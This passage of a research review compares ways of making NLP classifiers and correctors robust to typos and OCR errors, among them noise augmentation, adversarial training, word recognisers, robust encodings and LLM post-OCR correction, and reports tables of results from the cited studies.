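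They also trained a FLAIR model with noise drawn from the OCR confusion matrix instead of plain noise, which turns an l into a q as readily as into a 1. This model did at most slightly better than the one trained on plain noise, even though its training and test errors came from the same distribution, the most favourable case for realistic noise. But the test errors were also drawn at random, one letter at a time, and lacked the runs of errors found in real OCR output.

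### Learning the errors from an OCR engine

The same group returned to this weakness a year later in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2021). They observe that real OCR errors are unevenly spread, with most sentences read almost perfectly and a few garbled beyond recognition, whereas errors sampled from a confusion matrix affect every sentence by a similar amount.

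To imitate real OCR errors, researchers rendered 10 million sentences as images in 90 fonts, distorted the images and ran the OCR engine Tesseract 4 on them. They then trained a network to translate the clean text into Tesseract's output. During noise-augmented training, this network produces noisy copies of the training text by sampling one character at a time, so an error can depend on the errors before it.

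This time the test text was actual OCR output from rendered copies of the news sentences. The table shows F1 scores for the FLAIR model trained with the augmentation objective. The Tesseract 4 scores are for the hardest of three test versions, in which 16% of words contained an error.

| Noise in training | Clean | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
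| Plain random edits | 92.4 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Confusion matrix | 92.6 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Error generator, word by word | 92.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| Plain random edits, with embeddings learned from OCR text | 92.5 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 91.1 |

On Tesseract 4, training with plain edits gained 3.3 points, about 70% of the 4.7 points gained with the error generator. The confusion matrix added 0.6 points and the generator another 0.8, which is small but larger than the variation between runs. On a second task, labelling each word's part of speech, the generator beat the matrix by 1.5 points. All three kinds of noise did equally well on misspellings and on errors from the engine's older version. Realistic noise therefore did better than plain edits only when the same version of the OCR engine was used in training and in practice.

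Namysl and colleagues got their best result by retraining the FLAIR language model on the OCR output of their 10 million sentences, then applying plain random edits in the training for the task. This beat the error generator on every noisy test in the table, including Tesseract 3, whose errors were not in its training data. Even with no noise in the task training, the retrained language model raised F1 on Tesseract 4 from 84.7 to 88.2, though it lowered the score on clean text by about half a point.

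### Noise in a dialogue system

Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) report the largest gains in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*. They fine-tuned BERT for two tasks at once, on requests to a flight-booking system (ATIS) and a voice assistant (Snips). Intent classification identifies what the user wants, such as finding a flight, and slot labelling marks details such as the departure city. Adding noisy examples to the training data raised scores on noisy tests by an average of 11.5 points for intent classification and 17.3 points for slot labelling.

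These averages cover six kinds of noise, but text in capital letters accounts for almost three quarters of the average gain in intent classification and almost four fifths in slot labelling. Augmentation raised BERT's intent accuracy on Snips requests written entirely in capitals from 23.3% to 98.8%. Accuracy had been low because BERT's tokenizer broke the capitalised words into tiny pieces. Most of the remaining gain in intent classification comes from synonyms in the flight requests.

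Misspellings were a much smaller problem. The test replaced 15% of words with misspellings from a public collection of human errors. Without augmentation, intent accuracy was already 97.3% on ATIS and 98.7% on Snips, and augmentation added 0.5 and 0.1 points. Slot labelling gained more, rising from 87.0 to 94.3 on ATIS and from 91.2 to 95.3 on Snips, which left both within 1.3 points of the clean scores. Misspellings affect slot labelling more because the misspelled word can be the city or time that the model has to label, whereas the intent of a request like "buk a flight" is still obvious.

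The training misspellings were fairly realistic. The program misspelled 20% of words, using the mix of error types found in data on real errors (43% substitutions, 33% insertions, 18% deletions and 6% swaps) and taking new letters from neighbouring keys. Krone and colleagues didn't compare it with plain random edits, so their result shows that realistic noise was enough, but not that it was necessary. They also put misspellings into BERT's pre-training for 9,500 extra steps. That changed slot labelling by −0.2 points on ATIS and +0.7 on Snips, far less than retraining FLAIR on OCR text had done for Namysl and colleagues, possibly because the extra pre-training was short.

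### Corrupting text to train a corrector

*REVISE* (Shim, Hong and Lim, 2026) trains a separate Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to turn corrupted text back into the original, and leaves the model that does the final task unchanged. The training data are 30,000 samples based on Wikipedia. A program corrupts the text by deleting 7% of characters and inserting, substituting and swapping characters at a rate of 5% each. It also splits and merges words, drops or reorders a few whole words, and imitates a layout error by setting text in two or three columns and reading straight across them.

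Shim and colleagues tested the corrector on OCR output by measuring how often a search system found the right document for a question among its first one, three or five results. On VisualMRC, a set of web-page images, the average rate rose from 65.8% to 66.7%. On DUDE, a set of varied documents, they report a rise from 25.3% to 29.8%, but the twelve scores behind the second figure average 28.7%. Gains in answering questions were small. On receipts, F1 rose from 0.367 to 0.372 for one language model and from 0.448 to 0.450 for another.

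Shim and colleagues also trained correctors on a single kind of error. On DUDE, the corrector trained only on column-order errors did slightly better than the one trained on all kinds. On VisualMRC, a corrector for split and merged words matched the full one, while those for missing and extra letters did slightly worse than no correction. Shim and colleagues suggest that a specialised corrector makes unnecessary changes when its kind of error is rare. In these experiments, the training noise had to include the kinds of error found in the documents, especially the structural ones that character edits leave out. The error rates in the noise were approximate. Shim and colleagues based them on observation and earlier literature, and acknowledge that they lack a full statistical analysis of OCR errors.

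## Which kind of training holds up better on errors it did not see?

A model in use will meet errors it did not see in training. A fair comparison of adversarial training and training on simulated noise therefore needs test text with errors that neither method generated. Xu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of this kind, because OCR engines had read their test sentences from real handwriting.

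### Essay sentences and two OCR engines

Five teachers labelled sentences from Chinese primary-school essays for metaphor, personification (giving an animal or object human qualities) and parallelism. Each of the three test sets has a little over 2,000 sentences, of which 156 contain a metaphor, 64 a personification and 48 a parallelism. More than 20 people then copied the sentences by hand and photographed them, and two commercial OCR engines converted the photographs to text. Xu and colleagues report noise rates of 3.42% for Hanvon OCR and 6.11% for TAL OCR.

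BERT fine-tuned on clean text lost 2.6 points of F1 on metaphor, 6.4 on personification and 7.6 on parallelism when it was given TAL's output instead of the original sentences. Chinese BERT treats nearly every character as its own token, so a misread character usually replaces one token with another without changing the tokens around it. These errors therefore don't cause re-segmentation in the way that English typos do.

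Xu and colleagues built three simulators to produce noisy training text:

- The rule-based simulator draws insertions, deletions and replacements from a confusion matrix, using the same procedure as NAT but for tokens instead of letters.
- The attack-based simulator blanks out each token in turn to find where the model's output changes most. It replaces the token there with one that the confusion matrix lists as a real misreading.
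- The model-based simulator is a small transformer that learned from about 40,000 pairs of human and OCR transcripts. It writes noisy text one token at a time, so an error can depend on earlier ones.

They took the BERT they had fine-tuned on clean text and fine-tuned it again on clean and noisy text together. Their full method adds hard-example mining and a stability loss, the cosine distance between the model's outputs for a clean sentence and its simulated noisy copy. Before each round of training, the mining step computes the classifier's vector for every clean sentence and every noisy copy and ranks the pairs by the distance between their vectors. The model then trains only on the clean sentences and the copies furthest from their originals.

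Hard-example mining searches for the model's weak spots, as virtual adversarial training and SDBN-p do. Virtual adversarial training looks for the change that moves the output furthest, and SDBN-p picks damaging versions from a pool prepared in advance. Xu and colleagues also pick from a pool, but they fill theirs with simulated OCR errors. Their full method combines realistic errors with an adversarial search, so its results can't show which of the two approaches works better.

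The table shows BERT's F1 on the OCR text. "Random edits" inserts, deletes and substitutes tokens at random, and "merged simulators" uses all three simulators without mining or the stability loss. TextFooler replaces important words with near-synonyms. The last column is the plain average of the six scores.

| Training | Metaphor, Hanvon | Metaphor, TAL | Personification, Hanvon | Personification, TAL | Parallelism, Hanvon | Parallelism, TAL | Average |
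|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.787 | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.659 | 0.768 |
| Random edits | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.785 |
| NAT | 0.857 | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.736 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
| TextFooler | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| Merged simulators | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.794 |
| Full method | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.815 |

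### Where the full method's lead comes from

The full method scores highest in all six columns. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to mining and partly to their noise, which they consider more natural than that of the other methods, but judging by their own scores, the noise contributed little.

Adversarial training with TextFooler beat clean training in five of the six columns and NAT in four, although its training text contains synonyms and no misread characters, so it would be expected to fail on OCR errors. The merged simulators did about as well as TextFooler, with three scores higher, one equal and two lower. Using one simulator at a time gave averages of 0.788 to 0.790. (One published score for the rule-based simulator, 0.758, is impossible because it is higher than both the precision and the recall beside it. The average here uses 0.707, the value that the precision and recall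 imply.) All seven ways of altering the training text, from random edits to a network trained on 40,000 transcripts, averaged between 0.785 and 0.794.

The full method gained an average of 4.7 points over clean training. The merged simulators account for 2.6 of those, compared with 1.7 for random edits alone. The remaining 2.1 points came when Xu and colleagues added mining and the stability loss. They didn't try adding these to random edits or to TextFooler, so either might have gained as much from them.

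The drop from clean text to OCR text supports their argument somewhat better. Averaged over the three tasks, F1 fell by about 4.5 points after clean training, 3.8 after training with random edits, 3.7 with TextFooler, 3.3 with NAT, 3.0 with the merged simulators and 2.2 with the full method. The drop tended to be smaller when the training noise was more realistic. But the merged simulators' advantage over TextFooler is only 0.7 points, and much of every method's gain also appeared on clean text. Some of that general improvement could have come from the second round of fine-tuning, because the comparison lacks a model that had a second round on clean text alone.

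The test sets are also too small to measure differences of this size reliably. Finding one more positive sentence raises recall by 0.6 points for metaphor, 1.6 for personification and 2.1 for parallelism. On TAL's version of the parallelism test, the precision and recall figures imply that clean training found 29 of the 48 positives, TextFooler training 33, the merged simulators 32 and the full method 35, with 9 to 11 false alarms each, so the full method led TextFooler by two sentences. The six columns aren't independent tests, because both engines read the same sentences. Xu and colleagues report one score per method, without the variation between runs.

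Two of their general claims don't match their own results. They write that every method improved F1 on all three tasks, on both clean and OCR text. On personification, random edits, NAT and TextFooler scored slightly below clean training on clean text, and random edits and TextFooler also did so on Hanvon's output. They also write that each of the three simulators improved both BERT and RoBERTa on every task. For RoBERTa on metaphor, the rule-based and attack-based simulators lowered F1 on clean text and both OCR versions.

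The rule-based and attack-based simulators take replacements from the same confusion matrix, but the rule-based one samples errors by how often they occur, while the attack-based one places them where the model is weakest. RoBERTa's average F1 on OCR text was 0.784 after clean training, 0.788 with the attack-based simulator, 0.808 with the rule-based one and 0.812 with the model-based one. Searching for weak spots therefore raised F1 far less than sampling by frequency, as one would expect if common errors matter most. With BERT, however, the attack-based and rule-based simulators were about level (0.788 and 0.790). The simulators also differ in more than search, because the attack-based one only replaces tokens, while the other two insert and delete them as well.

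Mining and the stability loss seem to help only when used together. Xu and colleagues report that the stability loss improved metaphor F1 on TAL's output by 4.1%. The full method scored 0.871 there, so without the stability loss it would have scored 0.830 if the 4.1% is a difference, or 0.837 if it is a ratio. Either score is below the 0.852 of the merged simulators, which use neither part, and slightly below clean training. If the figures are right, mining alone lowered the score. One possible reason is that the copies that move the model furthest have often lost the original meaning, which is also a problem for worst-case searches.

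Xu and colleagues also wrongly say that Sun and colleagues retrained BERT on typos chosen to harm its performance. Sun and colleagues' Adv-BERT paper measures how much such typos hurt BERT but reports no retraining, so it isn't evidence about how well adversarial training on typos works.

### Adversarial training on words and on characters

TextFooler's good results on Chinese OCR text are surprising because, in an English experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, protection against word changes did not carry over to character changes. They trained BERT on film-review sentences from SST-2 using either their own Charmer search, limited to a single character edit, or TextGrad, which replaces words. Both versions used the TRADES objective, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked text. This works like a stability loss, except that a search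 produces the noisy copy.

They trained five models with each search for one pass through the data, then attacked every model with both kinds of change. The table gives the average for each group of five, with the spread in brackets.

| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Success rate of character attack | Success rate of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial, character edits (Charmer) | 87.2% (1.3) | 20.3% (1.2) | 95.2% (1.2) |
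| Adversarial, word replacements (TextGrad) | 80.9% (0.6) | 67.3% (4.9) | 71.4% (3.6) |

Each kind of training protected only against its own kind of attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that training on word replacements makes a model less robust to character edits. The character attack's success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.3%, but this isn't a clear worsening because the rise is smaller than the 4.9-point spread between models. The share of sentences the model gets right under attack fell more, because clean accuracy also fell. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed puts it at about 33% for ordinary training, 26% for TextGrad training and 69% for Charmer training.

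During TextGrad training, accuracy on clean text and under character attack rose for about the first 400 steps and then declined, while accuracy under word attack kept rising. We would expect this if many of the replacements change a sentence's meaning, so that the model learns from wrong labels.

The row for ordinary training may make adversarial training look more harmful than it is. The paper reports no spread for that row, and the figures match those of a ready-made public BERT that the paper attacks elsewhere. That BERT was probably trained with a different recipe. Charmer's 20.3% was also measured against the same search that the model trained on.

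The experiment doesn't include ordinary typos, but an earlier result allows a rough estimate. BERT still classified 86.1% of sentences from the same dataset correctly when Sun and colleagues' program looked for a harmful typo in one randomly chosen word. A person's single typo should do less damage, so an ordinary BERT would probably stay above 86%. The Charmer-trained model gets 87.2% right with no typos. So Charmer training probably helps little or not at all on text with one typo per sentence, and it may lower accuracy by a few points. It could help more on text with many errors or against someone who chooses errors on purpose.

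### Training on one kind of noise and testing on others

Like Belinkov and Bisk, the 2025 survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* uses "adversarial training" for some training without a search. It applies the term both to methods that build the perturbation into a particular model's loss function and to methods that train a general-purpose model on adversarial samples, which some studies generate at random.

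Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, used ten kinds of change to English text, including letters replaced by neighbouring keys, misspellings from Belinkov and Bisk's Wikipedia list, words missing their vowels or last letter, inserted symbols, and characters replaced by lookalikes. Some of these are deliberate attempts to get past a filter rather than accidents. The program altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and for several kinds of change the same setting also controlled how many letters changed within a word.

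They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one kind of noise, mixing the three levels, then tested it on that kind and the others. They also trained it on every kind except the one being tested, which is the most realistic case for a developer who can't foresee the next error. The table shows accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with half the words altered. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text was 90.4%.

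| Noise in the test | No noise in training | Same noise | Neighbouring keys | Natural misspellings | All other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring keys | 60.2 | 83.0 | – | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Natural misspellings | 65.6 | 85.5 | 74.3 | – | 73.1 |
| Last letter missing | 72.9 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Vowels missing | 51.6 | 84.7 | 69.7 | 64.9 | 71.0 |
| Symbols inserted | 52.3 | 82.6 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 74.9 |

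Training on the same kind of noise as the test worked best by a wide margin, but training on keyboard slips or natural misspellings also helped with errors not seen in training. A model trained on keyboard slips gained almost 9 points on natural misspellings, and one trained on natural misspellings gained more than 10 on keyboard slips. With a fifth of the words altered, both gains were about 4 points.

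Belinkov and Bisk had found no such transfer in translation, where training on keyboard slips did not change the score on natural misspellings. The two experiments differ in several ways. RoBERTa was pretrained on a large amount of web text before it was trained on simulated errors, whereas the translation models were trained from scratch. A model can also choose the right one of three labels without recognizing every word, while a translation has to account for all of them.

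Other pairs of training and test errors transferred badly. Training on words without their last letter lowered accuracy on neighbouring-key typos from 60.2% to 54.3%. Eger and Benz measured improvements relative to the clean score and averaged them over all kinds of noise for each of their three tasks.

| Noise in training | Part-of-speech tagging | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
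| The kind used in the test | 16 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| All kinds except that one | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other kind | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on a broad mixture of noise protected better against an unseen error than training on a single kind, in line with the translation results of Karpukhin and colleagues. The benefit was smallest in part-of-speech tagging, where the model must label every word's grammatical class, including those of misspelled words, and can rely less on the intact words. The high scores for toxic comments are partly a general improvement, because noise training raised the score on clean comments from 0.93 to about 0.96 (0.5 is chance).

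The results for matching noise probably overstate how well training on natural misspellings works. Eger and Benz don't mention dividing the Wikipedia list between training and test, so the model may have memorised many of the misspelled forms. They also didn't include a search-based method, so their figures compare only kinds of noise and don't show whether noise training works better than adversarial training.

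### Misspellings that people wrote

An adversarial search can also choose among errors that people are known to make. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 unusual spellings from about 18 million sentences, mostly from online comments. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, such as "republican" and "republikan" or "dirty" and "dirrrty". Many of the spellings are deliberate, for emphasis or to avoid a filter, so the collection represents online writing rather than accidental typing errors.

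TextBugger, a character-level attack that finds the words that matter most to a model and misspells them, could generate about 152,000 variants of some 3,000 offensive words. Only 7.1% of those variants appeared in a set of 34 million news comments. For ANTHRO, which uses misspellings collected from text that people wrote, the figure was 55.7% of about 29,000 variants. For five common offensive words, 52% of TextBugger's variants had each been written by at least 50 Reddit users, compared with 82% of ANTHRO's. So most of the strings that a character-level search can choose from are rare or absent in real text, at least for offensive words, and the search doesn't avoid them. These percentages count distinct strings, though, so the 7.1% could include the misspellings that people write most often.

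Le and colleagues turned ANTHRO into an attack that replaces each of the most influential words in a comment with the human-written variant that most lowers the probability of the right label. The attack succeeded against ordinary BERT on 72% of toxic comments, 82% of hate speech and 71% of cyberbullying. To defend BERT, they gathered variants from a separate set of 34 million news comments and trained the model on equal numbers of clean texts and texts altered with those variants. The attack's success rates fell to 41%, 30% and 35%, respectively.

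This protection extended to human-written spellings from a different source, though the two collections probably share many common variants. It was weaker against artificial misspellings. When the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, its success rate on toxic comments was 82% against ordinary BERT and 72% against the trained model. On cyberbullying, the rates were 88% and 67%. Training on realistic errors leaves a model largely unprotected against unrealistic ones, which is a serious problem when facing an attacker but a minor one for ordinary text.

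In one test that used no search, Le and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the words in 200 toxic comments with randomly chosen human-written variants. The score of the Perspective API, a widely used service that detects toxic comments, fell from 0.95 on the original comments to 0.90 with a quarter of the words replaced and 0.82 with half. The score of the BERT trained on human-written variants stayed fairly constant. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but since all 200 comments were toxic, it is presumably the share that the system flagged. They didn't train a BERT on TextBugger's edits or on random ones for comparison, so it is unclear whether the variants had to be realistic or whether any varied noise would have worked as well.

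### Leaving one type of typo out

In *Towards improving the robustness of sequential labeling models against typographical adversarial examples* (2022), Udomcharoenchaikit, Boonkwan and Vateekul left one type of error out of training. Their model labels each word in a sentence, for example with its part of speech. It is a recurrent network on top of ELMo, a language model that builds word vectors from characters, so an error can't change how a word is split into subword tokens.

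The experiment used English, Thai and German text. On each pass through the data, the training text contained fresh random deletions, substitutions, swaps and wrong capitals, except that Thai has no capitals. The test text contained only inserted letters, in every word of at least four letters. One version of the test inserted them at random, and the other used the gradient to search for the insertions that raised the model's loss most.

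Training on the other types of typo made the model more robust to both versions of the test in all three languages, without lowering scores on clean text. The gain could be large in an English task that divides sentences into phrases. When the search chose the insertions, the ordinary model mislabelled 98.5% of the misspelled words in prepositional phrases, and the most robust model mislabelled 51.3%. That model was also trained with a triplet loss, which teaches it to place a sentence's vector closer to that of its misspelled copy than to that of a random other sentence. The triplet loss helped only in this task, and plain noise training did as well or better in part-of-speech tagging and in finding names.

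Training on random typos therefore protected a model against a type of error it had not seen in training, even in the most harmful cases a search could find. This indicates that training can reduce the damage from worst-case errors without including them. Still, the model got half of those words wrong under attack, so it was far from safe.

They then trained the model on all types of typo and tested it on misspellings that people had made. On a small set of Thai tweets, each with at least one misspelling, noise training was not significantly better than ordinary training. The Thai models had been trained on conference papers, so unfamiliar vocabulary and style may have caused more of the errors than spelling did. Karpukhin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Reddit posts.

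Noise training also brought no gain on German sentences in which 4,706 of 115,801 words (about 4%) were misspelled. The ordinary model already had an F1 above 98 on them, which left almost no room for improvement. The artificial test, which inserted a letter into nearly every word, did the model much more harm, so large gains on that test were a poor guide to gains on text with natural errors.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

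More recent studies vary the noise in training rather than comparing noise with an adversarial search. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) varies the amount. Manuscripts in Coptic, an ancient language, are often damaged, and the paper's training and test texts contain simulated damage at several levels. Models trained with little or no noise did best on clean text, but lost about 20% of their score on average between clean and fully noisy test text. Models trained at the 50% or 100% noise level lost 6% on average and did worse on clean manuscripts. The paper recommends the 50% level as a compromise when a manuscript's condition isn't known in advance.

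*Beyond Clean Text*, the study of Bangla event detection, found that training on a mixture of clean text and error-ridden speech transcripts helped BERT-style models more than large language models and significantly narrowed the gap in robustness between them. Speech recognition errors differ from typing and OCR errors, so the result is only indirect evidence about either.

The strongest recent evidence that the kind of noise matters comes from *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026). Uzbek documents mix the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, sometimes within a sentence, and several letters look identical in both. An OCR engine may read a Cyrillic "а" as a Latin "a". The two look the same to a person, but a program treats them as different characters. Ochilov and colleagues trained a model to correct such errors in the output of the OCR engine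 Tesseract. They changed only the noise in the training data, keeping the model, text and training settings the same, and measured the character error rate on 5,204 lines from real scans.

| Noise in training | Character error rate on real scans | Change from raw OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (raw OCR text) | 5.78% | – |
| Random visual noise | 6.19% | 7.1% more errors |
| Lookalike letters from the two alphabets | 4.91% | 15.1% fewer errors |

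Training on random noise made the corrector do more harm than good, whereas training on random edits helped in most of the classification and translation experiments. The task probably explains much of the difference. A corrector rewrites its input, so if it learned to repair errors that don't occur, it can damage correct text. A classifier with the same training only becomes tolerant of strings it never receives. The errors the corrector had to fix were also unusually narrow, and random changes to a letter seldom produce its identical-looking counterpart from the other alphabet.

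Simulated noise of the right general kind can still differ greatly from real errors. Ochilov and colleagues also tried a corrector based on fixed rules, which restored 99.3% of the lookalike letters in their simulated test text but only 7.2% of those in the real scans. A third version of their trained model, with error types in the proportions they had counted in real documents, cut errors by 36.2%. That version was also trained on text in the style of the test documents and rejected any correction that changed more than three characters, so the better noise may account for only part of the gain. The proportions came from the same 5,204 lines used for the test, so the training noise was partly matched to the test errors.

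## Can text be corrected first, or read without subword tokens?

Adversarial training and noise-augmented training prepare the classifier to handle misspelled text. A developer can instead correct the text before classifying it, or build a model that takes letters as input rather than subword tokens, so a typo can't change how a word is split.

### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a small recurrent network in front of the classifier to predict the intended form of each word. The network receives the word's first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, without their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. It also uses the rest of the sentence. To train it, the researchers made one random edit to each word of a set of film reviews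 (a swap, a missing letter, an added letter or a neighbouring key) and had the network restore the original. This training needs no labels, and the same network can serve several classifiers.

The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the word through unchanged, send it to a second network with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, or replace it with a neutral word, "a".

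The researchers tested BERT on film-review sentences against a search that tries every allowed single edit until the answer changes. To make a second edit, the search keeps the most damaging first edit and runs again. They compared the recogniser with two kinds of further training, one using random single edits and the other adversarial training, which repeatedly added edited sentences that the current model got wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

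| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random edits | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ready-made spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser with second network | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

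Adversarial training improved results by 1.2 points against one edit but worsened them by 4.4 points against two. Even a ready-made spelling checker did far better. Pruthi and colleagues found that the adversarially trained models fitted their training data well but failed when the attack hit words they had not seen misspelled. They suggest that a recogniser learns more from each example because its training data includes the correct word, not just the sentence's label.

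The version that recognised words best was not the most robust. The recogniser got 6.9% of misspelled words wrong with the second network, against 10.6% when it fell back on "a". But the fallback to "a" leaves an attacker fewer outputs to choose from. Among all the possible misspellings of a word, 11.3% led to distinct inputs for BERT with this fallback, 14.7% with the second network and 30.3% when unknown words passed through. Having fewer outputs helps against an attacker who tries many misspellings. For ordinary typing, where errors aren't chosen to fool the model, the recogniser's error rate is probably the better guide.

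Replacing words with "a" also lowered accuracy on clean text in a test on 200 sentence pairs, where BERT judged whether two sentences meant the same. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser altered some correctly spelled names.

### One code for similar spellings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) sort the 100,000 most frequent English words into groups, give each group one code, and fine-tune BERT on the codes. They don't try to recover the intended word, but if a word and all its misspellings share a code, misspelling it can't change BERT's answer.

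Perfect protection would require very large groups. The string "aut" could be a slip for "at" or "aunt", so those two words need the same code. "Aet" could be "at" or "abet", and "abot" could be "abet" or "about", so "at" and "about" end up together although they have no misspelling in common. The more words share a code, the less BERT can tell apart. Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims stability (the misspellings of a word should reach few codes) and fidelity (different words should have different codes), and they choose the groups by a weighted sum:

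score = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

Both terms weight words by frequency. Fidelity is defined so that merging two words with frequencies a and b lowers it by 2ab/(a + b). If "at" makes up 0.5% of all words, "about" 0.2% and "abet" 0.0001%, merging "at" with "about" lowers fidelity over a thousand times as much as merging "at" with "abet". The grouping therefore tends to merge common words with rare ones. A misspelling that fits several words gets the code of the most frequent one, so "aet" is treated as "at".

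The codes make it possible to measure the worst case exactly. If the attacker may make one edit in every word, the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million versions. Most of those versions lead to the same few sequences of codes, so a program can run BERT on every sequence. For 66% of film-review sentences, all the versions lead to a single sequence.

Averaged over six language-understanding tasks, BERT with these codes was right on 71.3% of texts whatever the attacker did. Against a much weaker attack, plain BERT scored 6.6%, BERT trained on random edits 12.2%, and BERT behind the word recogniser 35.3%.

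However, accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. It fell by 10.7 points on film reviews and by 15.5 on one of the tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a single changed word can matter. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which the codes alter a sentence about Jeopardy! host Alex Trebek having a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. "Host" becomes "heart", "minor" becomes "mother" and "Los Angeles" becomes "less angeles".

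Robust codes are a poor choice for ordinary typing. BERT with robust codes scores 83.1% on film reviews with no typos, while plain BERT scored 86.1% in a test by Sun and colleagues with a typo in one random word. The two models were fine-tuned separately, but the comparison suggests that the codes would help only on text with many errors per sentence, or against an attacker.

### When the errors break the rules

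Both defences assume that errors follow certain rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues listed five: the attacker edits no word twice, does not change a word's first character, does not change its last character, skips words of fewer than four characters, and uses only lowercase English letters. They tested both defences on film reviews using their Charmer search, with up to ten edits per sentence, and then dropped one rule at a time. The table gives attack success rates. With all five rules applied, the rate against undefended BERT was 96.65%.

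| Rules in force | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Short words also allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last character also allowed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character also allowed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Any character allowed, including spaces | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Most attacks succeeded against the word recogniser even with every rule in force, since ten edits give a search many more chances than the one or two in the original test. Robust encodings stopped almost all attacks when the search used only lowercase letters and left the first and last characters unchanged, but they mostly failed when it could break any one of these rules. This is probably because the codes cover only expected misspellings. A word with a wrong first or last letter, or with a digit or space inside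 it, is usually not one expected edit away from any known word, so it gets the code for unknown words. The attacker can therefore hide whichever word matters most.

Real errors break these rules too. "9wn" for "own" changes the first character and introduces a digit, as does misreading a leading l as 1 in OCR. "Bv" for "by" changes the last letter of a two-letter word. OCR engines also split and merge words, and missing spaces were the most common keyboard error in the Korean data. Only the rule about first letters fits typing fairly well, because typists seldom get the first letter wrong.

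The search can try thousands of versions of a sentence and needs only one that does harm, so ordinary errors won't necessarily defeat the two defences 98% of the time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a more promising route to character-level robustness than correctors are. Their evidence supports this for deliberate attacks, but they didn't test any of the methods on text that people typed carelessly.

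Nguyen and Chen tested correctors on errors closer to ordinary ones, using 53,154 English typos that people had made and later corrected in public GitHub repositories. They counted how many each corrector repaired. The correctors had learned only from simulated errors in other kinds of text.

| Corrector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word recogniser, unknown words replaced by a marker | 0.076 | 0.294 | 0.120 |
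| Word recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.302 |
| FiRo | 0.514 | 0.463 | 0.487 |

The word recogniser repaired fewer than a third of the typos, and most of its changes were wrong. The test was unfavourable because the text was technical and the recogniser's 10,000-word vocabulary lacks many of the terms. FiRo, Nguyen and Chen's own method, lists the words within one edit of the typed word, usually a few dozen at most, and uses the neighbouring words to choose among them. This keeps the number of wrong candidates small even with a 100,000-word vocabulary. FiRo also beat adversarial training in every test they ran on the six language-understanding tasks, where a search had chosen the errors. Even so, about half of its corrections to the GitHub typos were wrong. Using such a corrector before a classifier that already tolerates most typos could do more harm than good.

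### Correction by large language models

A large language model has a far bigger vocabulary and uses the whole passage as context. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (the Swiss newspaper study) gives the most detailed recent figures. The study used 94 hand-transcribed snippets from newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001, ran five OCR engines on them, and asked language models to correct the output without rewriting it. The table shows the character error rate in per cent for four of the ten models.

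| OCR engine | Uncorrected | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-4o | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 10.88 | 3.41 | 4.13 | 5.09 | 7.63 |
| Tesseract | 9.34 | 6.34 | 6.48 | 7.97 | 9.09 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 4.63 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 3.65 | 4.42 |
| Apple Vision | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 4.11 | 4.80 |
| Google Document AI | 2.90 | 1.75 | 1.53 | 3.03 | 3.42 |

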